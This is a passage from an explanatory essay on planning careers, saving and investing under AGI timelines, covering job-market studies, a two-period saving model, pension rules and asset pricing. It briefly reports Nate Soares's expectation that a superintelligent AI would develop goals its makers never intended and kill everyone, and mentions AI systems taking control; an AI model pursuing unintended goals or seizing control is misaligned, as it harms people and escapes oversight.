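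Greenblatt has some sympathy for the counterargument that longer timelines may give more leverage to work on making the future better if humanity does keep control of AI, for example by preventing a small group from seizing power. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors describe as rough, reaches a similar view. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It finds that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, while efforts to improve the future if takeover is avoided probably have the most on timelines of more than ten years.

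The note doesn't give a multiplier, but it has most of the inputs for a crude one. It reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If one more person's contribution shrinks in proportion as the community grows, a year's work would count between 2 and 6 times as much in a 2027 world as in a 2035 world. The note also estimates that avoiding a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world, where society has had longer to prepare for everything else. This lowers the multiplier to between 1.4 and 4.6. If there were also twice as much risk to remove in 2027, it would be between about 3 and 9.

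Those inputs are all disputable, and a specialist whose skills are scarce this year could reasonably claim a higher figure. Still, a multiplier of 4 looks quite plausible, while 12 requires nearly everything to favor a high figure. So the leverage argument supports the brother working first and training later much more strongly than it supports him never training.

Forethought draws a similar distinction. It considers it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can do direct work immediately should focus on short timelines, but most 22-year-olds aren't in that position.

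### What 80,000 Hours advises

Todd gave a fuller account of his planning in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026 to go with his new careers book. He uses three scenarios. In the first, the AI companies are right and have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, with AGI following between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach stops yielding improvements and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

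Todd disagrees with people who think everyone should act as if the short scenario were true because the world would be least prepared for it. He objects that many people could do very little in that scenario. A student who starts college now might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government could be "maybe like 10 times, 100 times" more able to help than a new graduate. So a graduate may do better to plan for the medium scenario and accept the risk of being too late, while a senior official, who has less left to gain from preparation, can concentrate on the short one.

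A person's ability to help rises with experience, but the value of each contribution falls as more people join in. Todd suggests averaging the two views, which means planning for a date a little later than the shortest scenario. The primer turns this into a rule of thumb that people under 24 should usually put career capital first, people over 30 should usually use the skills they have, and those in between could go either way.

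That seems about right, but the figure of 10 to 100 times overstates the gain from the slow path. It describes people who reached influential positions, and most people who join a government don't. If one entrant in twenty ends up 50 times as effective and the rest stay as they were, the average gain is about 3.5 times (these numbers are invented too). That is close to the gain from the brother's doctorate, but it takes ten years rather than five. If entrants did no useful work during those ten years, the path would need 14 useful years to break even. Government careers look much better than that only because junior officials do useful work too.

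The brother also doesn't know yet whether anyone will hire him. Todd says that many jobs in AI safety are very competitive, though he has seen plenty of people move into the field within months. He suggests that they:

1. take a crash course in the main problems, views and organisations;
2. work out which broad kind of role suits them;
3. ask people in the field what would make them a strong candidate in three months;
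4. apply widely for jobs and fellowships, and finish a small project they can show to employers.

If nothing comes of it, they can spend a year or two learning a useful skill somewhere else, such as a start-up or a government department. For the brother, a round of applications takes a few weeks and could show whether he should work first. If he gets a good offer, he can take it and keep the doctorate as a fallback; if he doesn't, the "work now" row of his table was not a real option.

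Fit could matter more than any of this. The 80,000 Hours primer estimates that people can achieve at least ten times more in a path that really suits them, and says it's probably better to excel at something for two years than to be mediocre at something directly relevant for four. The tenfold figure is a guess, but even a fivefold difference would outweigh the gain from the doctorate. In support of fit, a reader of the student's post said that the most effective people they had known felt drawn to their fields and hadn't picked them by calculation. Feeling drawn to the work reduces friction, which makes it easier to keep going for years.

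### Two plans that are old enough to check

In December 2024 the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic wrote a plan for people who, like him, expected AGI in about three years. He defined AGI as AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. His main rule was that the only work that matters is work that has to happen before AGI, because AGI can do the rest. By this rule, people should skip stepping stones. For example, someone who plans to spend a year at an unimportant company to get the credentials for an important one should apply to the important one now.

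Two years later, his forecast has been partly right. He expected AI agents to do multi-day coding tasks competently by the end of 2026, and they now often complete much larger projects when the results are easy to check. He also expected the US government to lock down the leading AI companies in late 2026, nearly nationalising them, and that hasn't happened. By February 2026 he had moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029, saying that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and that AI had affected the real world less than he expected.

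Counting from December 2024, the new median leaves five useful years instead of three. A one-year course that raises someone's output by 30% lowers their total output over three years but slightly raises it over five. Levin's two-year master's needs seven years to break even, so it lowers total output in both cases. His advice to skip stepping stones was therefore too strict about short courses, but still right about longer ones for anyone who took the median at face value.

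Renewing a plan like this is the greater danger. Someone who always expects AGI in three or four years will never start anything that takes five, even if they end up working for another twenty. The brother can guard against that by redoing the calculation each time he renews the plan, using his full probability distribution over timelines, including the 25-year scenario.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a more relaxed plan in the spring of 2023, around his 29th birthday. He decided to act as if he had four years before AI progress forced him to change what he was doing, and then three more before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. Four years was shorter than his median estimate for the first phase. He compared it to the start of an undergraduate degree, when each month is about 2% of the total, so time matters but there is still room to learn. He gave about 70% of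 his effort to his current research and 20% to learning things with no immediate use, such as how generative models work. He wanted a more relaxed plan partly because he had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, which he thought had probably made him less productive.

His four years end in the spring of 2027. He had said the first phase would end when AI companies saw themselves as building models that would soon be transformative, and by May 2026, according to Todd, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying they planned to automate AI research within a few years. So his timing looks good so far. His plan also depended less on timing than Jurkovic's did. If the transition had come in 2025, he would have spent a fifth of his effort over two years on studies that hadn't yet been useful, and if it comes in 2035, he will have made plenty of use of them.

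### Jobs and degrees outside AI

Someone who doesn't want to work on AI still has to guess which jobs it won't affect. New graduates in the United States already worry about this. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a 21-year-old with an engineering degree from Georgia Tech who sent about 450 applications, had about 19 interviews and got no offers. Young recent graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but economists aren't sure that AI is the reason.

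The best evidence that AI has contributed to it comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI automates the work rather than helping people do it, and pay changed much less than the number of jobs.

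The updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data through June 2026. It finds no widespread job loss across the economy, but young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025. Some critics attribute it to sharp changes in interest rates rather than to AI. The same economists reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

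Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found much less to worry about. They used June, July and August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

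Both findings can be right. A graduate who wanted to be a data analyst and now works in a shop isn't counted in an exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. The household survey also includes far fewer recent graduates than the payroll data, so it could easily miss a modest rise in unemployment. The studies suggest that AI is making it harder to start out in certain occupations, and that most of the people affected are finding something else to do. That is bad news for someone halfway through a degree aimed at one of those occupations, but less so for the 30-year-old, who already has experience.

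The Stanford team, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), suggests that AI may hurt beginners most because it replaces codified knowledge, the book-learning at the core of formal education, more easily than the tips and tricks people pick up at work. Young workers have relatively more codified knowledge. Employment has grown strongly in fields such as management and repairs, where people mostly work alongside AI.

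Ord expects something similar even from much more capable systems. In the interview with Wiblin, he compares a newly trained superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it wouldn't yet have the experience to run a large company. He thinks it could take six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job, though many copies pooling their experience might shorten that.

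If experience protects people, beginners need to get some while employers still hire them. That favours degrees with long placements, and paid work during a degree, over an extra year of lectures. It is also a reason to do some tasks without AI while learning. Ord notes that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it.

These studies sort people by occupation, not degree, so they don't show whether a history degree is safer than an accounting degree. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd says he expects skills to gain value if AI can't easily do the last part of the job, if they are useful for working with AI, if people would buy much more of what they produce at a lower price, and if they are hard for others to learn. Healthcare does well on the third test, but accounting does badly because most people need their accounts done only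 once a year. Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant is hard to automate but fairly easy to learn, so wages there may only keep up with everyone else's. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had big pay rises.

Partial automation often helps the people in a job before it hurts them. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, so branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only when customers started banking on their phones. Radiologists spend about a third of their time reading images, which AI does well, and there are more radiologists than before. Someone who leaves such a job at the first sign of automation could miss its best years.

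With AI, though, those years could pass quickly. Todd describes an AI that can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year, so that it does 4% after one year, 32% after two and nearly everything after three. A student who checks today's employment figures before starting a four-year degree could see no effect and still graduate into an occupation that has stopped hiring. Long professional training is the riskiest choice. By the formula above, ten years of medical training that triples someone's pay needs 15 paid years to be worthwhile, though medicine may offer them even after AGI if patients or regulators insist on human doctors.

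Todd thinks a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large and could take a long time to close. For someone already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks the case for complex physical work is stronger than it used to be, at least until robots can do it. But his comparison is about pay, and the payroll study found that the damage so far has mostly been to hiring. Suppose the office job pays $90,000 and the trade $60,000 (invented figures again). The office job's advantage disappears if the student has a one-in-three chance of not being offered it and earning nothing, although in practice he would find other work in the meantime. A student with good grades and a placement that usually leads to a job can still reasonably choose the office. One who is borrowing heavily for a degree with no clear route into work has good reason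 to consider the trade seriously.

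## Deciding how much to save

Whatever work the 30-year-old and her brother choose, they have to decide how much of their pay to save. So far she has only worked out whether a year's pension payments are worth making. The total amount to save is harder to decide, because people who expect AGI soon recommend everything from saving nothing to saving more than usual.

### Soares, Musk, Levin and Todd

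Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he still has the 401(k) (a US workplace pension) from his time at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. He thinks humanity has a less than even chance of lasting another decade, because he expects a superintelligent AI built with today's methods to develop goals its makers never intended and kill everyone.

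Elon Musk also thinks saving for retirement is pointless, but his reason is that he expects abundance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that in January 2026 he told people not to worry about putting money away for 10 or 20 years' time because "It won't matter". He predicts that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and that AI and robots will eventually produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, regardless of what they earned or saved.

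In *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin (not Trevor Levin, who gave the earlier master's degree example) recommends spending sooner. He argues that people in their thirties or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one spent after 2050. If AGI goes well, the price of a family trip to Italy will mean much less to them in 2040 than it does now, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He doesn't advise maxing out credit cards, and in the comments he narrows the claim to young people saving for retirement in a world they imagine will be roughly like that of 2026.

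One commenter replying to Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, objects that hurrying through a bucket list makes sense only if superintelligence will take away one of the opportunities. That seems like a good way to choose what to spend on, and it favours things that can't wait, such as a trip with elderly parents. But it does little to support saving, because money left over in a very rich world would still have been better spent earlier.

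Benjamin Todd (2024) gives the opposite advice in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommending building up large savings because AGI could make human wages collapse. He returned to the subject on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI*, in a segment called "Save more money".

Soares and Musk expect opposite futures, but a pension would be useless in either. Todd disagrees with both because he gives more weight to futures in which people still need money but can no longer earn it.

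### A model with two periods

A small model shows how much that weight matters. Suppose someone earns one unit of income in the first half of her adult life and nothing in the second. She saves a share *s* at no interest, so she lives on 1 − *s* in the first half and *s* in the second. She cares equally about both halves.

Suppose also that she has log utility, meaning that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing. Let *p* be the chance that her savings matter, in the sense that she is alive in the second half and has nothing else to live on. If they don't matter, her wellbeing later is the same whatever she saves. She then wants to make this as large as possible:

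ln(1 − *s*) + *p* ln(*s*)

At the best *s*, saving a little more costs her exactly as much now as it is expected to gain her later, so 1/(1 − *s*) = *p*/*s*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *p* / (1 + *p*)

If her savings are certain to matter, she saves half her income. At *p* = 0.5 she saves a third, and at *p* = 0.2 she saves a sixth.

David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies global catastrophes, has proposed a simpler rule, which is to multiply what you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. Someone who would normally save 50% would save 25% if that chance were one half, and 10% if it were one fifth.

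His rule leads to less saving than the formula because it leaves out how valuable the first savings are. At *p* = 0.2, someone following the rule spends 90% of her income now and leaves 10% for later. Under log utility, an extra unit is worth nine times as much to her later as it is now. Weighted by the one-in-five chance, it is still worth 1.8 times as much, so she should save more. Denkenberger says his initial calculations also gave somewhat more saving than his rule. He kept the rule because people are more likely to use a simple one, and because most of his readers are young enough to adjust later.

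People who worry about poverty more than log utility implies should save even more. Economists measure this worry with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. When the coefficient is 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value they get from another unit of spending. When it is 2, doubling their spending quarters that value. For a coefficient *γ*, the best saving share *s* satisfies *s*/(1 − *s*) = *p*^(1/*γ*).

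| Chance that savings matter | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Denkenberger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| 20% | 17% | 31% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 24% | 5% |

Someone with a risk aversion of 2 who thinks there is an 80% chance her savings will be useless still saves 31% of her income, more than three-fifths of what she would save if she were sure to need them.

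The 50% in the top row is high because retirement in the model is as long as working life. If she works for 30 years and is retired for 20, log utility gives a saving share of 40% when savings are certain to matter, 25% at *p* = 0.5 and 12% at *p* = 0.2. The proportional reductions are similar in both cases, so she can apply the model roughly by cutting what she would save in an ordinary world by about a third at *p* = 0.5 and about two-thirds at *p* = 0.2.

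Other income matters more than the length of retirement. The model assumes that she would have nothing to live on without savings. Under log utility, having nothing is infinitely bad, so her best choice is to save something however small *p* is. Suppose instead that a state pension, an inheritance or existing savings will give her an amount *z* in the second period, measured as a share of her first-period income. The best share to save falls to (*p* − *z*)/(1 + *p*). At *p* = 0.2, a *z* of 0.1 cuts her saving from 17% to 8%, and a *z* of 0.2 cuts it to zero.

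This makes Soares's choice easier to understand. If extinction had the same 50% chance of happening each decade (a constant hazard rate), he would have a 12.5% chance of being alive in thirty years, and the basic formula would give a savings rate of 11%. But if his 401(k) and other assets already equal an eighth of his expected future earnings, the model gives a rate of zero. So the odds that could justify his decision to stop saving would not justify a 22-year-old with no savings in never starting.

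### What counts towards *p*

Denkenberger's rule uses the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived, while *p* in the model is the chance that savings matter. *p* could be much higher than Denkenberger's figure, because a person can be poor after AGI, or somewhat lower, because she might die in a car accident or inherit a house before she needs the money.

The 30-year-old's own *p* depends on which futures she counts. She guessed earlier that a pension would do her half as much good if a few people hold the abundance as in an ordinary future, so she might count half of that future's 25%. Here is what log utility gives, on her invented figures and with no other income:

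| Futures in which she thinks savings matter | *p* | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI before she is 60 | 15% | 13% |
| Any ordinary future | 20% | 17% |
| Ordinary, plus half of "abundance held by a few" | 32.5% | 25% |
| Ordinary, plus all of "abundance held by a few" | 45% | 31% |

Her timeline is the same in every row, yet the share she saves more than doubles.

Age also matters, because someone close to retirement has much less room to cut back than a young person with the same timeline. A 55-year-old with that timeline has a 50% chance of reaching 60 before AGI arrives, so if she has nothing else to live on, her *p* is at least 0.5 and she should save at least a third.

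### If wages fall first

Todd argues for saving more because wages could fall well before governments set up new ways to support people, or before goods become so cheap that lower wages don't matter. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that there is roughly a one-in-three chance of wages falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance of it happening within a century. New technology could keep wages up for a while by making workers more productive. But technological progress will probably slow eventually, and investment can't create more of the land and energy that workers need to produce anything.

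A one-in-three chance of that is a strong reason to have savings, but it doesn't show how large they should be. Someone who saves a share *s* of her income puts aside *s*/(1 − *s*) years of spending for every year she works. Over the five years to the 30-year-old's median for AGI, ignoring investment returns, that comes to:

| Share saved | Years of spending covered after five years |
|---|---|
| 17% | 1 |
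| 25% | 1.7 |
| 33% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 |

Saving half her pay won't give a typical worker enough to live on for the rest of her life if AGI soon makes her labour worthless. In the comments on his post, John-Clark Levin says most of his readers don't have time to save enough before AGI, though he still endorses an emergency fund. A commenter replies that investments too small to support someone for life can still help her get by for longer. Consumer goods would probably get cheaper, so the money would go further, although Levin and the commenter both expect land and housing to be exceptions.

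The benefit of saving depends on how long the gap lasts. If it lasts a year or two, ordinary savings can cover it, and saving 25% rather than 17% could let someone keep a flat they would otherwise lose. If it lasts for decades, hardly anyone can save enough, and people's security depends mainly on whether the government supports them. The commenter adds that people in countries without large AI companies to tax have a reason to save more, because any basic income there would probably be lower than in the United States.

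Many people don't have even the small version of this protection. Alongside Musk's advice, Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. Fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. Musk is the richest man in the world, so his standard of living doesn't depend on his forecast being right, but someone with $1,500 in the bank who took his advice would be relying completely on that forecast.

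Savings meant to cover a gap in wages are also useful if AGI arrives late. They would let the 30-year-old leave a declining occupation and retrain instead of taking the first job she could find. Denkenberger's rule has an exception for people who expect AI to automate their jobs soon, though he suspects that being able to change direction quickly is worth even more than savings.

### Will savings keep their value?

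The essay predicting that capital will matter more than ever after AGI argues that factories are easy to buy today but talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began, and it had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX far surpassed it. If AI can replace the best engineers, anyone with enough money could run as many copies as they like. Capital would then buy results more reliably, while people without capital would lose their main source of income and bargaining power.

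The essay then argues that nobody is likely to undo the resulting inequality, because states will have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer need. Large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and rarely from deliberate political choice.

This argument is about society, and it doesn't follow that someone with a modest pension should add to that pension. The essay's author told critics that whether to save wasn't really the question, and that the essay encourages people to do ambitious things before AGI instead of safely accumulating capital. In the essay, "capital" includes data centres and factories as well as money. The owners of data centres could end up running the world while a woman with $80,000 in an index fund gets nothing from those data centres.

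The critics concentrate on that second possibility. A saver's money might not survive the transition if AI systems take control, if the great powers fight over AGI, or if whoever controls the AI replaces markets with central planning. The new rulers might share wealth equally, or they might favour their friends, in which case their goodwill would matter more than savings. Even if her savings survive, they may add little to her life. Someone who could buy a planet for what a house costs today wouldn't gain much from being able to buy two, whereas the same money could have got her a noticeably better flat in 2027. One reply is that extra money might buy extra years of life, and that living twice as long could be worth nearly twice as much.

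A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues that the possible returns on saving are too large to ignore. Investing $1,000 today would look sensible if it grew to $1 million by 2040 and could buy entirely new and better things. The commenter also finds little worth buying in 2026 apart from free time.

In the two-period model with log utility, the rate of return has no effect on the share she should save. A higher return makes each dollar saved more useful, but it also means she needs to save fewer dollars, and the two effects cancel out. With a risk aversion of 2, the second effect is stronger. A future in which her savings grow a thousandfold is then weighted at only a thousandth of its probability, so even a 25% chance of it adds almost nothing to *p*. A thousandfold return is a reason to save more only for someone whose wellbeing keeps rising steeply with wealth, as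 it might if money bought centuries of life.

John-Clark Levin has a different objection. For small savings to buy a meaningful share of the cosmos, the concentration of power would have to fall within a narrow range, high enough to lock billions of people out permanently but too low for the very richest to dispossess everyone else. He thinks it highly unlikely that having $300,000 invested instead of $100,000 when AI takes off would measurably change anyone's share of resources outside the solar system. He seems right, though $300,000 could matter a great deal to someone who has to pay rent for several years without a job.

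This dispute changes the 30-year-old's saving less than one might expect. She gives half weight to the future where a few hold the abundance, which is roughly what she would get from a 70% chance that her savings survive and a 70% chance that they then buy something important she would otherwise lack. If the critics persuaded her to lower both figures to 30%, her *p* would fall from 32.5% to about 22%, and the share of income she saves would fall from 25% to 18%. The chance of an ordinary future keeps her saving from falling further. The dispute matters more to someone who gives an ordinary future only a 2% chance. She would save 2% of her income if money were worthless after AGI, and 21% if it kept its full value in the future where a few hold the abundance.

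People with the altruistic aim must also choose between saving money to use after AGI and giving it away before. A reader of the essay on capital compared the two for $1 million, which is two billionths of the world's wealth of about $500 trillion. Saved, it could perhaps have ten times the influence of average money, because few people would be spending theirs on the long-term future. The reader also guessed that an extra $10 billion for AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, so $1 million would cut it by about one in a million. If a share of influence over the future is about as valuable as an equal reduction in the risk of losing it, giving now is tens of times better. The reader acknowledged that other reasonable guesses could reverse this, but they would have to be very different. Denkenberger likewise suggests that altruists who cut their retirement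 saving donate much of the difference.

### If everyone saved to own the machines

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models what would happen if everybody expected wealth to buy a share of AI's output. It starts with a standard growth model in which identical households decide each year how much to save. They don't know when transformative AI will come. When it does, AI takes over all human labour and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Each household then receives a permanent allocation of AI labour, which earns the wages that people used to earn.

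The results depend on how the model shares out AI labour. A household with *k* times the average wealth gets AI labour in proportion to *k*^λ. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had handed each one an AI worker. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more AI labour.

With λ at 0, households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later, which is Levin's argument for the Italy trip. With λ at 1, they start by saving about 80% of output, since their wealth on the day AI arrives permanently determines their income. One-year interest rates then start at 10–16%, depending on the timeline, compared with about 3% when λ is 0. Households won't lend at lower rates because only capital, not loans, earns a share of the AI labour in the model.

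Every household has the same wealth, so when they all save more, their shares stay equal and they have given up spending without gaining anything. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each household acts sensibly but they all end up worse off.

Maresca describes the 80% as extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate it. The figure also depends on leaving out catastrophe, which would make saving less attractive. The model uses log utility, like the two-period one, so the gap between 80% and less than zero comes entirely from the rule for sharing out AI labour. This supports treating ownership after AGI as a central question for savers, though the model doesn't help them answer it.

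Extra saving gains a small saver very little AI labour if λ is well above 1, which Maresca considers plausible. Suppose a household has a tenth of average wealth and doubles it. With λ at 1, its AI labour rises from 10% to 20% of what an average household gets. With λ at 4, it rises from 0.01% to 0.16%, still almost nothing. If control of AI goes mostly to the very rich, extra saving barely improves the position of someone with a modest income, although it could still cover her rent for a while.

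The prisoner's dilemma applies only if most people expect transformative AI. Maresca took the timelines from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, and the average household's expectations probably differ a lot from those forecasts. If only a minority saved more, they would increase their share of wealth, but this advantage would shrink as more people came to expect transformative AI.

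### What people did when they feared nuclear war

People have planned around the end of the world before. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989, only 29% said so.

The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war reduced saving by shortening the future people planned for. He tested this in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) by adding measures of the perceived nuclear threat to a standard equation for saving in the postwar United States. In an earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), he had found a large and statistically significant effect but didn't regard the tests as conclusive. Other changes over those decades could have affected both fear and saving.

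Slemrod (1990) then compared nineteen rich countries in 1981–84, in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war was likely, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, holding other influences constant. That looks too large to take literally, because it would imply that the 23-point fall in American pessimism between 1983 and 1989 by itself raised saving by about 9 points of income. With only nineteen countries, a few unusual ones can also have a big effect on the result.

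The survey of individuals is more convincing because it doesn't depend on differences between countries or decades. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone interviews with Americans in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and the relationship held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. Anxious people might still differ from others in ways the survey didn't capture.

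Expecting an early death seems to have a similar effect. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (*YOLO*, 2019) surveyed about 4,500 people and found that the young underestimate their chances of survival, while older people overestimate theirs. The young give too much weight to rare, vivid dangers such as plane crashes and animal attacks. In a standard model of lifetime saving, the average person with these beliefs reached retirement with about 26% less than if they had used official death rates.

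Actual behaviour fitted the model. Pessimists were more likely to save nothing or to rely heavily on credit cards, and the link was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. Heimer and colleagues are cautious about calling the link causal, though it remained after they controlled for income, education and numeracy.

These studies suggest that people who expect a shorter future save less, as the two-period model predicts, but they don't show that saving less is the right choice. AI catastrophe is at least as vivid as a plane crash, so the same bias could affect someone who has just read a frightening forecast. But careful forecasters give AI catastrophe a far higher probability than anyone could justify for a shark attack. Before she cuts her saving, the 30-year-old should at least write down her estimate on an ordinary day and see whether it has changed a month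 later.

### Pension rules that make mistakes cheaper

In the United States, people can often take money out of a pension before old age, so saving in one doesn't always rule out spending the money sooner. Jeff Kaufman, who planned his private life around an ordinary future, explains the rules in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024). He wrote it for people who keep their savings in ordinary accounts because they expect the world to change enormously before they are old.

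Employer contributions are the biggest help. Many US employers add money when a worker pays into a 401(k). The income tax and 10% penalty for emptying a traditional account early usually apply until the age of 59½. AARP, the American association for older people, gives the example of someone in a 25% tax bracket who takes out $10,000 and loses $3,500. The employer's money can more than make up for that. Suppose she is in that bracket and has $10,000 of pay to use, ignoring investment growth:

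| What she does with $10,000 of pay | What she can spend |
|---|---|
| Takes it as pay | $7,500 |
| Pays it in with no employer match, then withdraws early | $6,500 |
| Pays it in with a 50% match, then withdraws early | $9,750 |
| Pays it in with a 100% match, then withdraws early | $13,000 |

A match of just over 15% is enough to cover the penalty. So even a worker who expects to need the money in three years and is sure she will never retire should usually contribute enough to get the full match. She needs to check when the employer's contributions become hers to keep, and whether the plan allows withdrawals while she still works there.

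With a Roth account, by contrast, she pays tax on the money before it goes in and can take it out tax-free in retirement. In a Roth IRA, which she opens herself, she can withdraw what she paid in at any time without tax or penalty. Kaufman points out that she can often get at Roth 401(k) contributions too, by moving them into a Roth IRA. If she withdraws the growth early, she generally owes income tax on it as well as the penalty. For someone in the top federal bracket, that adds up to 47%, compared with 23.8% on gains in an ordinary investment account. A saver who expects her investments to rise sharply and wants to spend the gains before she is 59½ should therefore be wary of putting too much into a Roth.

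Some plans also let members borrow from their pension, but a loan is poor protection against losing a job to AI. TIAA, a pension provider, warns that a worker who leaves her employer often has to repay the balance within 60 to 90 days. If she can't, the loan becomes a withdrawal, and she owes tax and the penalty on it.

Pensions also protect savings from creditors. Kaufman notes that US bankruptcy law shields roughly the first $1.5 million in retirement accounts. A 401(k), though not an IRA, is also safe from creditors who win a lawsuit. Means tests for public support generally ignore retirement accounts too, and he expects future rules based on wealth to do the same. This could be valuable if wages collapsed and governments helped only people with few assets. The bankruptcy protection can disappear once the money leaves the account, according to Upsolve's *Can Bankruptcy Take Your 401(k)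 or IRA?*, so someone close to bankruptcy should get advice before emptying her pension to pay her debts.

The 30-year-old has fewer options because she can't withdraw anything from her pension until she is 60, so it wouldn't help if her wages collapsed at 38. If she decides to save 25% of her pay, she might put just enough into the pension to get her employer's full contribution and keep the rest where she can reach it. If the next few years are ordinary, she can probably move some of that money into the pension later.

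## Deciding where to put savings

The 30-year-old could keep her savings in cash, bonds, shares or a home. Friends who expect AGI tell her to buy shares in AI companies, but whether that is good advice depends on other investors' expectations as well as her own.

### What the price of an AI share already includes

According to the efficient market hypothesis, market prices already reflect what the public knows. If a share is obviously too cheap, people buy it until it isn't. So an investor could be right that AGI is coming and that a certain company will profit from it, yet still earn no more than an ordinary return, because the price she paid already allowed for both.

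Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share in an AI company will be worth $300 if AI automates most office work within a few years and $50 if it doesn't. If investors put the chance of such automation at 20%, they will pay about 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 50 = $100, ignoring interest and any allowance for risk. A buyer who agrees with them expects no gain. A buyer who puts the chance at 40% values the share at $150, and one who puts it at 10% values it at $75.

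Expecting AGI can justify buying AI shares for two reasons. A saver might expect it more than the market does, in which case she is betting that the shares are underpriced. Or the shares might insure her by paying out in a future where she would badly need the money. People buy fire insurance knowing they will probably lose money on it, and someone whose job AI threatens could sensibly buy AI shares at a fair or even slightly high price.

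### Do markets underrate AGI?

The best evidence that markets expect AGI later than many forecasters do comes from interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People save less if they expect to be rich or dead soon, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract money. Companies would also borrow more to build data centres, which would push rates up further.

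In the simplest version, the real rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is how fast their spending grows, and *σ* is how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1 (log utility), growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the benchmark Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%.

The link is weaker in practice. Across countries and years, they find that real rates rise by about half a percentage point on average for each one-point rise in expected growth. Even so, going from 1% growth to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates, although this extrapolates far beyond their data. For the other half of the argument, they cite studies from Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, or after learning they had been too pessimistic about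 how long they would live.

Nobody should expect a rate of 31% today, because AGI might not come. The rate implied by the 30-year-old's own forecast depends on *q*, the chance that money still matters in thirty years. Under log utility and with an ordinary rate of 2%, a bond that pays out only then should yield roughly 2% + ln(1/*q*)/30 a year.

| Chance that money still matters in thirty years | Real rate |
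|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 74% | 3.0% |
| 32.5% (ordinary future, plus half of "abundance held by a few") | 5.7% |
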